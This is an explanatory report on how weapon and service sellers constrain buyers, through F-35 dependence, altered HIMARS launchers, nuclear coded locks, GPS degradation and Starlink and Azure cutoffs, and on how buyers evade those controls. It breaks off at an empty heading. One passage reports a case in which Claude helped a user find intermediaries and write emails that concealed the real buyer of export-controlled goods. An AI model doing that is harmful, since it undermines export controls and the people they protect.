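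In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, said it was possible to "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone, meaning that a buyer could get around the maker's software restrictions. He also said that even without updates, the jet would still be better than other fighters, TechSpot reported. Outsiders cannot verify the jailbreaking claim, as The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) points out. Even if it's true, the Dutch would still need spare parts and fresh recordings of Russian radars.

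### Britain's demand for the source code

The fear that the United States could switch off an ally's F-35s long predates the 2025 rumour. In March 2006 Paul Drayson, Britain's defence procurement minister, warned that his government would cancel a $21 billion order for the aircraft, then known as the Joint Strike Fighter, unless it got full access to the computer codes. The Washington Times (2006) explained that without that access the jets would effectively remain under American control and could be "switched off" without warning.

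Britain made this demand before committing to the next phase of the programme, when it had the most leverage. It planned to buy more aircraft than any other foreign partner, and it brought technology that the programme needed. Australia backed the demand, and on 14 March officials from both countries told Congress that they would not sign the next agreement without guaranteed access to the technology they needed to operate and sustain their aircraft, according to FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*.

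Drayson wanted what he called "operational sovereignty". FlightGlobal reported that President Bush and Prime Minister Blair then issued a joint statement that Britain would be able to "successfully operate, upgrade, employ and maintain" the aircraft, though officials were still working out the details. The House of Commons Defence Committee still urged the government not to sign unless the Americans promised by the end of the year to disclose all the technical information Britain needed, according to DefenceTalk. *Lord Drayson signs joint strike fighter deal* (2006) reports that the committee's members also wanted a "plan B" in case Britain had to withdraw. Drayson signed on 12 December, saying that he had received "the necessary assurances".

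The assurances had limits. Britain had asked for its own reprogramming laboratory and renewed the request in 2006. The United States definitively refused in 2009, according to the aviation writer Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ. He says the Americans judged that their partners were committed and would assume the United States would always act in good faith.

Britain shares a laboratory at Eglin with Australia. AIN (2020) reported that it began producing files for their F-35s in temporary premises in June 2018 and moved into its own building in February 2020. An official told Janes that it allows the countries to reprogramme data quickly for "sovereign missions". Bronk said that Britain and Australia can modify and create their own files significantly more than other partners can, including Norway and Italy, which share a separate laboratory.

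Britain therefore gained a good deal of control over what goes into its mission data, but the work still takes place on an American base under American rules. Britain's influence may also be declining. Bronk noted that it first planned to order 138 aircraft and has bought 48, while Australia already has 72 and flies them nearly twice as much. Australia now competes with Britain to be the most favoured partner.

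### Israel's exemptions

According to TWZ, Israel is the only operator that has negotiated the right to fly its F-35s outside the ALIS and ODIN network, install its own software and do the heaviest maintenance itself. It also has a dedicated test aircraft.

Israel still depends on spare parts from abroad, although it appears to have extra sources of them. The US Air Force also lists Israel among the countries that pay for the mission data work at Eglin, though it is unclear how much Israel uses it. According to Defense.info's *A Tale of Two Air Forces*, Israel's fleet is ready because it has adequate spare parts and maintenance resources, but the same approach would probably not work for hundreds of aircraft spread across several regions.

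Israel's exemptions show that much of the F-35's dependence on the United States results from American policy. The aircraft can operate outside the American network if the United States allows it, and other buyers have had to accept stricter terms for nearly the same jet. Dependence on parts is harder to negotiate away, because someone still has to make them.

### Turkey's removal from the programme

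Turkey, a NATO member, acquired Russian S-400 air defence missiles in 2019. The United States considered them a security risk to the F-35 and removed Turkey from the programme. It also kept six aircraft that Turkey had already paid for, according to Chatham House's *Turkey’s S-400 saga shows the hard realities of defence procurement* (2026). Congress passed a law in 2019 forbidding F-35 sales to Turkey while it has the S-400s, and the United States also imposed sanctions.

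Turkey's case shows whether a buyer will change its policy to get supplies back, but not how fast a fleet would decay without the seller's support. The United States withheld the F-35s themselves, and Turkey never operated the aircraft, as Middle East Eye notes.

Turkey kept the missiles for more than six years. Daily Sabah (2025) reported that in December 2025 the Turkish defence ministry said its position on keeping them had not changed. Several compromises had failed, including a proposal to remove vital components and store them at a site under American guard.

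Today.Az's *Kremlin* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Turkey's foreign minister asked President Putin in June 2026 to approve moving the S-400 missiles to another country, and that they were by then in storage rather than on active duty. Turkey needed Russia's permission because Russia, like the United States, controls what buyers do with its weapons. In September, Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said the transfer could go ahead with Russia's explicit consent and guarantees against any further transfer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Russia open to Türkiye transferring S-400s to friendly country*.

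On 1 December 2026 President Trump said Turkey had agreed to "get rid of" the S-400s and the United States would supply it with F-35s. Turkey's defence ministry did not immediately comment, Holland and Pamuk (2026) reported in *Trump says Turkey agreed to get rid of Russian S-400 defenses*. Two days later Turkish officials said contacts would continue, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Defense officials*. The two governments were still discussing where to send the missiles. The United Arab Emirates was one possibility, according to Xinhua's *Trump pledges F-35 sales to Türkiye after Ankara gives up S-400 system* (2026).

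Congress could still stop the deal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged in June that the law did not allow the administration to readmit Turkey under the circumstances at the time, according to a lawmakers' letter described by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Al-Monitor's *Will Democrats block Trump’s push to deliver Turkey F-35s, lift sanctions?* (2026) explains that Democratic control of the new Congress also complicates the deal.

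Removing Turkey from the F-35 program achieved one American aim immediately, because no country has been able to use Turkey's S-400s to study its own F-35s. The removal has been slower to change Turkish policy. It did not prevent the S-400 purchase, but seven years later it may have helped produce a promise to undo it. The friendly relations between Trump and President Erdoğan may also have contributed to that promise.

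Turkey has also spent those years reducing its need for American aircraft. It has developed its own stealth fighter, the KAAN, just as it earlier wrote its own software for the F-16. Army Recognition expects Turkey to have to balance the KAAN, a small fleet of European Typhoons and any future F-35s. The United States will have less leverage if Turkey can choose among three fighters.

### How dependence does on the four tests

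The seller has leverage for as long as the buyer needs its support, but withholding that support takes time to have an effect. If a country used its F-35s to bomb a target that the United States had forbidden, the United States could stop the next shipment of parts the same day, but the jets might keep flying for weeks.

This dependence gives the seller some visibility into how the aircraft are used, mostly as a by-product. Orders for parts show how a fleet is wearing, and the logistics network sends data from each mission back to the seller. TWZ reports that several countries have built firewalls to withhold some of that data. The United States may learn more about a foreign F-35 this way than an inspector could from a serial number, but it cannot count on getting data about a particular strike.

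The main weakness of withholding parts is that it cannot block one use of an aircraft and leave the rest alone. The same engine part serves a raid the seller has forbidden and a patrol over the buyer's own capital, so withholding it punishes the buyer for what it has already done and weakens its defence against everyone else. The threat can deter a government that expects the punishment and cares about it. Carrying it out would breach the seller's contracts and give every other customer a reason to buy elsewhere.

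The F-35's dependence on its seller is very hard to escape. Smuggling the parts would be extremely difficult, and Bronk estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the aircraft. Most buyers cannot do what Israel did, and those that could build a replacement would need years to do it.

Mission data come closest to letting the seller hinder some operations and not others, and they are also the closest parallel to an AI vendor's updates. The files describe the threats in an area, so the United States could in principle refuse to update them for one region while still supporting the buyer's defence at home. Attacking in that region would become more dangerous for the buyer's pilots, but they could still do it.

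## Limits built into weapons and services that can be switched off

A seller needs a built-in limit to rule out one particular use from the first day, which withholding parts for an F-35 cannot do. To stop a use already under way, it needs a service that it can withdraw. The US government has used both methods, and two American companies have withdrawn services from foreign armed forces.

### Launchers that could not fire the longer missile

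From June 2022 the United States sent Ukraine HIMARS, truck-mounted launchers, with satellite-guided rockets that fly about 80 kilometres. The same launcher can normally fire ATACMS, a ballistic missile with a range of up to 300 kilometres. *US modifies HIMARS provided to Ukraine* (2022), from the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, describes a *Wall Street Journal* report from that December that the United States had secretly altered the 20 launchers it had supplied so that they could not fire long-range missiles. The Journal cited American officials.

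Officials said they wanted to reduce the risk of a wider war with Russia, and they worried that Ukraine might break its promise not to hit Russian territory with American weapons, according to The War Zone's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can’t Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles*. The alteration to Ukraine's HIMARS launchers therefore backed up a promise that inspectors could not have enforced.

The altered launchers would not fire ATACMS even if Ukraine bought some on the global market, DW reported. The United States was refusing to give Ukraine the missile, but eight other countries had it in service, including Poland, Romania and Turkey. A lawful transfer would have needed American approval, so the alteration mattered mainly if one of those countries broke its promises to the United States.

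The Pentagon refused to discuss the launchers' configuration, so explanations of how the limit worked are informed guesses. The War Zone suggested that the launchers might have a version of the software without the functions needed to fire ATACMS. A physical block would be harder to design, because the missile comes in a sealed container designed to match the dimensions of the smaller rockets' container. The site also speculated that software could reject target coordinates inside Russia, but it had no evidence that anyone had done this.

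Ukraine is not known to have had an ATACMS to fire before the United States supplied the missile, so nobody learned whether Ukrainian engineers could have undone the alteration. The limit did not keep Ukraine from striking deep inside Russia with other weapons. On the day the *Journal* published its report, Russia's defence ministry said that Ukraine had attacked two air bases hundreds of miles inside the country with converted Soviet-era drones.

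American policy then changed. On 17 October 2023, after Ukraine's military said it had used ATACMS for the first time, the White House confirmed that it had provided the missiles (Ostiller, *White House, Ukrainian military confirm provision of ATACMS to Ukraine*, 2023). Satellite images confirmed damage to five helicopters at Luhansk, in occupied territory, according to OSW's *Ukraine attacks with ATACMS missiles. Day 603 of war* (2023). It is unclear whether technicians had restored the original launchers or Ukraine fired the missiles from others.

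After that, the United States relied on permission instead. Russia's defence ministry said Ukraine fired six ATACMS missiles into Russia in November 2024, and that it shot down five and damaged the sixth (Michigan Public, 2024). By late spring 2025, the Pentagon had quietly introduced a review that let Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth bar such strikes, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Pentagon has quietly barred Ukrainian long-range strikes in Russia with US missiles*. The Pentagon refused at least one Ukrainian request to hit a target in Russia. The review also covered European weapons that rely on American intelligence or components, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster Espreso.

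This arrangement was far more selective than the altered launchers, because officials could consider each target separately. It was weaker in that, as far as is publicly known, nothing in the missile itself prevented an unapproved launch. The rule worked because Ukraine depended on American help and risked losing it by launching an unapproved strike.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

In the 1950s the United States began stationing nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them for allied forces to use in a war. An American custodian was supposed to stay with each weapon until the United States released it. But in 1960 a congressional committee found that some allies could have launched weapons on their own, particularly those on aircraft ready for immediate take-off (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues 2023, *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023*). President Kennedy halted deployments to allies until the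 weapons were more secure.

The remedy was the permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right number. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy ordered these locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. He included the weapons of American forces in Europe, though he could have limited the order to those meant for allies.

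Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, described the hardware in a study attached to the order. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset code. Some bombs could not take that device yet, so a combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needs in order to work. The plugs for those bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, would be kept in self-destructing safes.

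Wiesner distinguished four aims, each technically harder than the one before:

- stopping one deranged individual from using a weapon
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or in combat
- making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it by force

He expected the available locks to give "probably decisive" protection against a deranged individual and to deter unauthorised use by the forces holding the weapons. The locks could not fully guarantee that a captured weapon would be useless. He wrote that such a guarantee would require engineers to develop a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

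Capture is the most severe durability test, because a captor has time, tools and no relationship with the owner to protect. Later locks come closer to passing it. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, pieced together their likely design from unclassified documents. Modern codes have 6 or 12 digits, and a weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong attempts. The lock appears to interrupt something every detonation needs, such as the high-voltage supply to the detonators. The secret needed to arm the weapon is stored elsewhere, so a captor cannot discover it by taking the lock apart. Bellovin concluded that the early locks could have been bypassed with difficulty, but that the newest type appears impossible to bypass. He has never had a security clearance, so this is an outsider's inference.

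The American military strongly opposed the locks at first. Officers resented the suggestion that they could not be trusted, and they feared that a lock might fail when they needed the weapon. According to Bellovin, the generals accepted the locks because they could then move weapons closer to the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

Installing the locks took much longer than planned. Wiesner's study estimated that the full programme could be finished by August 1964, but ten years after that date, some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks. Bellovin mentions an apparent stand-off in 1974 between the army and the air force of one of those countries over the American weapons there. According to his *The Prehistory of Public Key Cryptography*, half of all the locks were still mechanical combination locks in 1981, and the first of these had only five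 digits.

According to a well-known story, the code was eight zeros for years. Kristensen and colleagues attribute the story to Bruce Blair, a nuclear security expert, who wrote that the locks were not properly activated until 1977. They tell it in a passage about weapons in Europe, but Bellovin connects the code to strategic missiles based in the United States. If Bellovin is right, the story is weak evidence about the bombs stationed with allies. It still illustrates how operators can defeat a lock's purpose without breaking it, by choosing a code that everybody knows.

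No one is known to have used an American nuclear weapon without authority, but this is not due to the locks alone, because they have never been the only barrier. *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States keeps 100 to 120 bombs at six bases in five NATO countries. At the bases where allied aircraft would carry the bombs, American units look after them and would hand them over only on orders.

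A permissive action link controls who can authorise the use of a nuclear weapon by keeping it inoperable until the crew enters a code. Once the crew has armed the bomb, the link does not restrict which target they strike. Allies have had little ground for resisting these links, because the United States kept ownership of the bombs and could withdraw them. A country buying conventional launchers or aircraft, by contrast, can look for a seller who imposes fewer conditions.

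### A deliberately worse signal

Until 2000, the United States made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate worldwide, under a policy called Selective Availability. A GPS receiver works out its position by timing radio signals from several satellites. The US military added small, changing errors to the timing of the civilian signal. Radio waves travel about 100 metres in a third of a microsecond, so a tiny timing error produces a large error in distance. Military receivers had the keys to remove the errors, but civilian ones could usually fix a position only to within about 100 metres.

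The policy was meant to keep enemies from aiming weapons with an American service, and at first it withheld accuracy from anyone without a military receiver. But during the 1991 Gulf War, the United States had too few military receivers, and many of its troops carried civilian ones, so it turned the errors off for the duration of the war.

Engineers also found a way to correct the errors without keys. In differential GPS, a ground station whose exact position is known compares that position with the one GPS gives, calculates the error and broadcasts a correction to nearby receivers. During the 1990s the US Coast Guard ran a differential GPS service to help ships navigate, which corrected errors that another part of the government had added on purpose.

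President Clinton ended the policy of adding errors to civilian GPS signals at the start of May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved up to tenfold overnight. He said the United States had shown it could deny GPS signals in a particular region when its security was threatened. The government later decided to build its next generation of satellites without the ability to add these errors.

Selective Availability distinguished users only by their equipment, so an ambulance driver and an enemy gun crew with the same civilian receiver got equally inaccurate positions. Denying the signal in one region would distinguish them by location instead, which is little better if both are in that region. Selective Availability worked as long as getting around the errors cost civilians more than the extra accuracy was worth to them, which was no longer the case by the late 1990s.

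GPS is also on the border between a built-in limit and a withdrawal of service. Its operators could change the quality of the signal whenever they chose, without altering customers' receivers. Any seller that still runs the satellites, servers or networks behind a product can do the same, including an AI company that hosts its own model.

### Starlink over Kherson

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Ukraine's armed forces came to depend on it soon after Russia's invasion in February 2022, because its portable terminals kept units connected where other networks had failed. They used it to fly surveillance drones and direct artillery.

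Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk ordered a senior engineer to cut coverage over areas including Kherson in late September 2022, while Ukraine was trying to retake territory in the south. The account came from three people familiar with the order, according to a summary of the investigation in ARISE News. Employees deactivated at least 100 terminals, and the cells for those areas went dark on SpaceX's internal map, along with some in Donetsk province further east.

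Ukrainian troops had no warning. According to a Ukrainian military official and others near the front, soldiers lost communications, drones lost their connection and artillery units struggled to aim. Ukrainian forces were trying to surround a Russian position in the town of Beryslav, and the official said the encirclement "stalled entirely".

SpaceX told Reuters that the news agency's report was inaccurate but did not identify an error. Musk did not respond to questions, though he had written in March 2025 that "we would never do such a thing". The report relies on unnamed sources, and the people best placed to confirm it have denied it or, like Ukraine's presidency and defence ministry, refused to comment. Still, sources inside the company and at the front described matching events, and SpaceX's general denial does little to weaken the report's details about terminals and places.

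The damage done by the order is harder to assess. Ukraine began its offensive in the region on 29 August and had recovered Kherson city and the rest of the province west of the Dnipro river by 11 November, according to Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*, so the cut-off didn't prevent the area's liberation. An encirclement might have trapped Russian troops who instead remained free to fight or retreat, and losing communications during battle may have led to Ukrainian deaths, but the summary of Reuters' account gives no casualty figures.

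This form of control was about as fast as possible but very crude. SpaceX could disable terminals in a war zone from its offices in the United States. But it switched off a whole area, so everyone there lost service, whether they were directing fire or calling for a medical evacuation. One man gave the order, and Ukraine had no procedure for contesting it.

### The American pause of March 2025

On 3 March 2025, three days after President Trump and President Zelensky argued on camera at the White House, the United States paused military aid to Ukraine. It then paused intelligence sharing, which CIA Director John Ratcliffe confirmed on 5 March. By 7 March Ukraine had also lost access to commercial satellite images it obtained through a US government programme. Maxar, which supplied many of them, said the government had made the decision.

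These measures took effect at very different speeds. Intelligence is most useful when it is fresh, so Ukrainian forces felt its loss within days, especially in choosing targets for long-range weapons. They could still study old satellite images, but those would not show where Russian units had since moved. Ukraine also reportedly lost American support for the jammers on its F-16 fighters, which protect the aircraft by confusing enemy radar. The jammers kept working but would have become less useful as Russia altered its radars, much as an F-35's mission data go out of date.

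The worst harm probably occurred in Kursk, a Russian region where Ukraine had held territory since August 2024. Russian forces advanced rapidly there during the pause and retook Sudzha, the main town Ukraine controlled, at about the time the pause ended. Some Ukrainian officials blamed the loss of intelligence for many deaths. However, Russia already had Ukraine's supply roads under fire, and its offensive would very likely have made progress anyway. The pause worsened Ukraine's position, but nobody can measure well by how much.

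The United States restored aid and intelligence on 11 March, after Ukrainian negotiators in Saudi Arabia accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. The administration had paused both to change Ukraine's negotiating position, and it had some success within about a week. Ukraine had not been accused of misusing American help, so the pause makes little sense as a limit on how that help was used. A foreign supplier can therefore use a service as leverage for purposes other than the one an army accepted it for.

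Unlike the Kherson order, the pause was also the decision of an elected president conducting foreign policy. Congress and the press could challenge Trump over it, which made it more legitimate in the United States, though not much more welcome in Kyiv. The US government used Maxar, a private American supplier, to cut off a foreign military.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft withdrew part of its service from Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, because the unit had broken its terms. From 2022 the unit reportedly used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to store intercepted phone calls between Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. It had decided that its own systems could not hold an entire population's calls, according to *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025).

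Microsoft's terms forbid the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public about its work for Israel's defence ministry, the company said that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no breach of its terms. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged in the same statement that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did in government clouds supplied by other companies.

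On 6 August the *Guardian* reported on the archive of phone calls, after a joint investigation with the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. Microsoft opened another review nine days later and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. On 25 September, fifty days after the article, Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services.

Smith, the company's president, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft reached the decision without ever looking at the ministry's data. The investigators used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements and emails. They found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s article, including evidence about the ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access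 in light of our customer privacy commitments".

Microsoft cannot see how customers use software on their own servers. For data on Microsoft's own cloud, Smith cited commitments rather than a technical barrier. Those commitments have commercial value because most customers, especially intelligence agencies, would avoid a cloud company that inspected their files. But they left Microsoft enforcing a rule about how customers use their data without looking at the data. It could see how much storage the unit was using, but a very large amount of storage is not in itself a sign of surveillance.

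Another obstacle is that the staff closest to a military customer, who have the best view of its work, also have the most to lose by reporting it. The embassy officials who hesitated to report badly stored night vision devices were in a similar position. *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*, from the Israeli news site Ynet, reports that the head of Microsoft's Israeli branch and several other executives left suddenly in May 2026. Headquarters had sent a team to examine the branch's work with the defence establishment, and particularly whether the branch had reported reliably to headquarters. Microsoft did not give a reason for the departure. If Ynet is right to link it to the inquiry, people in the company may have known more than its leaders did.

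The publicity that prompted Microsoft to act also gave the unit time to prepare. Within days of the *Guardian*'s article, the unit appears to have moved the archive, which held as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. Israeli officials later told reporters that the unit had backed up its data and that the cut-off had done "no damage" to the military's operational capabilities, Berger notes. The officials had an interest in saying so, but the timing of the transfer makes their claim plausible.

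Microsoft therefore stopped its own part in the surveillance, and perhaps some processing that the unit had to rebuild elsewhere, but it probably did not stop the surveillance itself. This may be enough for a company that mainly wants to avoid contributing to something it considers wrong, but it would disappoint anyone hoping to protect the people whose calls were recorded.

The withdrawal was nonetheless more selective than the other two. Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions and left its cybersecurity work for Israel in place. It told the ministry of its decision and gave officials a chance to show that their use had complied with its terms, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. No soldiers are known to have lost a service during a battle. Acting slowly let the customer avoid the cutoff, but it also reduced the risk of cutting off a customer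 who had done nothing wrong.

Microsoft published that summary in early June 2026, as Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls* (2026) reported. The company promised closer checks before signing national security contracts, periodic reviews of how its policies apply when circumstances change, and a channel through which employees can raise concerns anonymously. These reforms should improve its judgment about whom to supply and its chances of hearing about misuse from its own staff. But none of them involves inspecting customers' content, so Microsoft would still rely on other people to tell it what a customer is doing.

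Berger sees the case as proof that private companies, as well as governments, can use "kill switches" against state surveillance. He thinks this is valuable because courts and internal watchdogs often fail to restrain security agencies. He also warns that agencies will avoid foreign providers if such withdrawals become common, and asks who would check that a company had stopped the right programme. Microsoft's promise to let the customer respond to the evidence partly addresses the concern about checking, although Microsoft still judged the response itself.

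### Is refusing to extend a service the same as switching it off?

In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones, guided through Starlink, towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. The drones lost their connection near the coast and the attack failed. The best-known account of what happened, from Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, is partly wrong. The book originally said that Musk had secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast.

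Musk replied that Starlink had never been active there. He said he had refused an urgent request to turn it on as far as Sevastopol because agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He later added that American sanctions on Crimea prevented SpaceX from providing the service without government approval. Isaacson then corrected his own account, writing that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage reached Crimea and that Musk had declined to extend it for the attack.

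The correction changed nothing for the drones' operators. Their boats stopped responding, and Musk could have prevented that by saying yes. Someone who cares only about outcomes might conclude that he blocked a Ukrainian operation in Crimea, just as he reportedly did near Kherson, and that the difference is a technicality.

But the two decisions affected Ukraine differently. Near Kherson, troops had planned an advance around a service they already had, and they might have brought other radios had they known they would lose it. Losing it left them worse off than if SpaceX had never offered it, whereas the refusal to cover Crimea left Ukraine's service unchanged. Most people make a similar distinction between refusing to help someone and withdrawing help that person already relies on.

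Refusing to provide a service can do almost as much harm as cutting it off if the customer doesn't know in advance that it will be unavailable. Ukraine thought it had Starlink coverage near Crimea and relied on it, and then it failed. SpaceX could have prevented the misunderstanding by privately telling Ukraine exactly where the service ended. A public map would have been riskier, because it could have shown Russia which waters were safe from Ukraine's drones.

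A moving front line makes the distinction harder still. Suppose that a company blocks its service in occupied territory so that the occupying army cannot use captured terminals, a real concern once Russian forces began to obtain them. When the defending army advances into the blocked area, its soldiers lose their connection, even though the company has switched nothing off and has only failed to update a boundary. Ukrainian soldiers reported outages of this kind as they advanced in the autumn of 2022. Here it seems more reasonable to treat the omission as a withdrawal, because the company knew that the army relied on the service and was moving.

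Refusing also has a practical advantage, because a customer who has to ask for an extension reveals where and often why it wants the service. Musk could refuse to support Ukraine's attack on Sevastopol without affecting other users because Ukraine had told him about it, and the Pentagon could refuse individual ATACMS strikes in 2025 for the same reason. Microsoft received no such request from Unit 8200, which already had its storage and could fill it without explaining itself to anyone.

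## How buyers have escaped sellers' controls

Unit 8200 appears to have moved its archive before Microsoft cut off its storage, and many other customers have got around sellers' controls. Armed forces have broken promises, passed weapons to militias, flown aircraft for decades without the seller's support and altered drones to remove their limits. A few controls have never been defeated, as far as is publicly known, but hardly anyone is known to have had the chance.

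There are six kinds of escape, and they differ greatly in the skill, time and money they take.

| Kind of escape | What it gets around | Clearest case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise | Contract terms | Guatemala's Jeeps | Documented |
| Passing goods to others | Limits on who may have the product | American armoured vehicles in Yemen | Documented, but one buyer denies that it was a transfer |
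| Keeping equipment running alone | Dependence | Iran's F-14s | Documented, but the numbers are uncertain |
| Replacing the controlled part | Dependence, built-in limits | Turkey's F-16 software | Documented |
| Defeating a lock | Built-in limits | Altered Chinese drones in Ukraine | Documented |
| Changing supplier | Dependence, remote disabling | Russia's own satellites after Starlink | Reported by Ukrainian intelligence |

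### Weapons passed to others

Guatemala needed no technical skill to misuse its Jeeps, and buyers can give weapons to someone else almost as easily. In February 2019 CNN reported that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had passed American-made arms, including armoured vehicles and anti-tank missiles, to militias fighting on their side in Yemen. Some of the fighters had links to al-Qaeda, and some vehicles reached the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that the two countries were fighting. The Pentagon said it had not authorised any such transfer.

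An Emirati official replied that one of the militias fought under Emirati supervision, so its vehicles had never left the coalition's possession. If a seller accepted that argument, a buyer could arm any group it claimed to supervise. The United States opened an investigation, but the buyers faced few consequences. In May 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency to push through about $8 billion in arms sales to Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Jordan without the usual congressional review.

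Restricted goods also reach buyers through traders who never made any commitment to the seller. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examined 705 AI-related components from Russian drones and other unmanned systems. More than half came from companies headquartered in the United States, despite sanctions and export controls. Most were ordinary commercial electronics. A chip maker that sells millions of these through distributors has little chance of learning where each one goes.

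AI models can also help buyers escape controls this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. The user had Claude look for Chinese and Hong Kong middlemen who could supply European-made goods, and draft emails that hid who wanted the goods. Anthropic banned the account and noted that such purchases are hard to spot because each request looks mundane by itself.

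### Starlink terminals in Russian hands

Russian forces used thousands of Starlink terminals that smugglers had obtained through the Central Asian black market, according to TechSpot. The terminals connected units along the front, and Russia later mounted some on attack drones. The Washington Times (2026) pointed out that SpaceX could not simply switch off service along the front, because Ukrainian troops needed the same network there.

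It was also hard to tell the two sides' terminals apart. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026), an article in the Russian exile outlet The Insider, reports that Ukraine had about 200,000 terminals by autumn 2025, but only half had come through official channels. Many Ukrainian soldiers therefore used terminals whose origins looked much like those of the Russian ones.

SpaceX first imposed a speed limit on Starlink terminals. Around the end of January 2026, terminals started to lose their connection when they moved faster than about 75 to 90 kilometres an hour, just below the cruising speed of the Russian strike drones that carried them, according to TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions*. This hampered the drones but did not affect stationary terminals, such as those in trenches.

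Ukraine's government approved a "whitelist" of permitted Starlink terminals, which its defence ministry ran with SpaceX, according to the ministry's *Countering russian drones*. Users registered through either DELTA, a Ukrainian military platform, or Diia, the government's public services app. SpaceX then deactivated terminals registered in neither, Kolomychenko (2026) wrote for the Carnegie Endowment. OSW (2026) dates the main cut-off to 5 February.

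The Starlink cut-off clearly damaged Russian communications, but it did not paralyse the army. An adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry called the result a "disaster" for Russia and said that assaults had stopped in many areas. Ukrainian officials had an obvious interest in saying so, but Russians complained too. Andrei Medvedev, a Moscow politician and state broadcasting executive, described "a hellish mess". A source in Ukraine's General Staff said only that Russian attacks had declined in parts of the front, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). OSW found that Russian troops were still gaining ground in Kostiantynivka and Kupiansk during the same days.

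It also cut off some Ukrainian units that had not yet registered. At first, the ministry updated the list only once a day, so a unit could wait some time to get its connection back.

Few sellers have closed a gap in their controls so quickly. SpaceX could do it because its terminals don't work without its satellites, and because the lawful customer wanted the check and did most of the paperwork. A missile works without further support from its maker, so a register can't disable one that has reached the wrong militia.

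Russia had meanwhile been working on a replacement. Ukrainian military intelligence told Reuters that by November 2026 Russia was using its own new satellite network, Rassvet, for military communications over Ukraine (Flynn, 2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*). Kolomychenko had argued in February that Russia could replace Starlink. SpaceX's cut-off still left the Russian army without a comparable network for months.

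### Iran's F-14s

Before the 1979 revolution, Iran ordered 80 F-14 fighters from the United States and received 79. After the new government broke with Washington, the United States stopped supplying parts and support. When Iraq invaded in 1980, many Western observers expected the F-14s to become useless soon.

Iran's F-14s flew throughout its eight-year war with Iraq. In February 1985, more than five years after the United States cut off supplies, Iran flew 25 of them over Tehran together. Mechanics stripped some aircraft to repair others, Iranian factories learned to make certain parts, and agents bought or stole the rest abroad. That year, American investigators broke up a ring that had been stealing F-14 parts from US Navy stores and shipping them to Iran.

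The United States was still trying to cut off this supply decades later. After the US Navy retired its F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon stopped selling their surplus parts, Congress banned such sales, and a contractor shredded retired aircraft to keep their parts from reaching Iran.

Iran also used up its American long-range missiles and had to develop a substitute, the Fakour-90, but did not announce that it was in production until 2018. By then the fleet was much smaller. Recent outside estimates put it at about 40 F-14s, with far fewer able to fly on a given day. In June 2025, 46 years after the revolution, Israel released footage of strikes on F-14s parked at an airport in Tehran.

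Nobody outside Iran knows how much money this effort cost. It kept a useful fighter in Iranian service through the war when Iran most needed one, but afterwards Iran was left with a shrinking fleet of increasingly outdated aircraft. The American cut-off failed to ground the F-14s but did prevent Iran from having a modern air force.

An F-35 operator would probably find this harder than Iran did with the F-14. The F-35 relies on a worldwide computer network and on threat data from a laboratory in Florida, which the F-14 did not, and its sealed electronics are harder to copy than the F-14's parts. But Iran managed under wartime bombing and sanctions, with almost no friendly suppliers. A rich European country would start with better factories and could share the work with other operators in the same position.

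### Turkey's new software for old fighters

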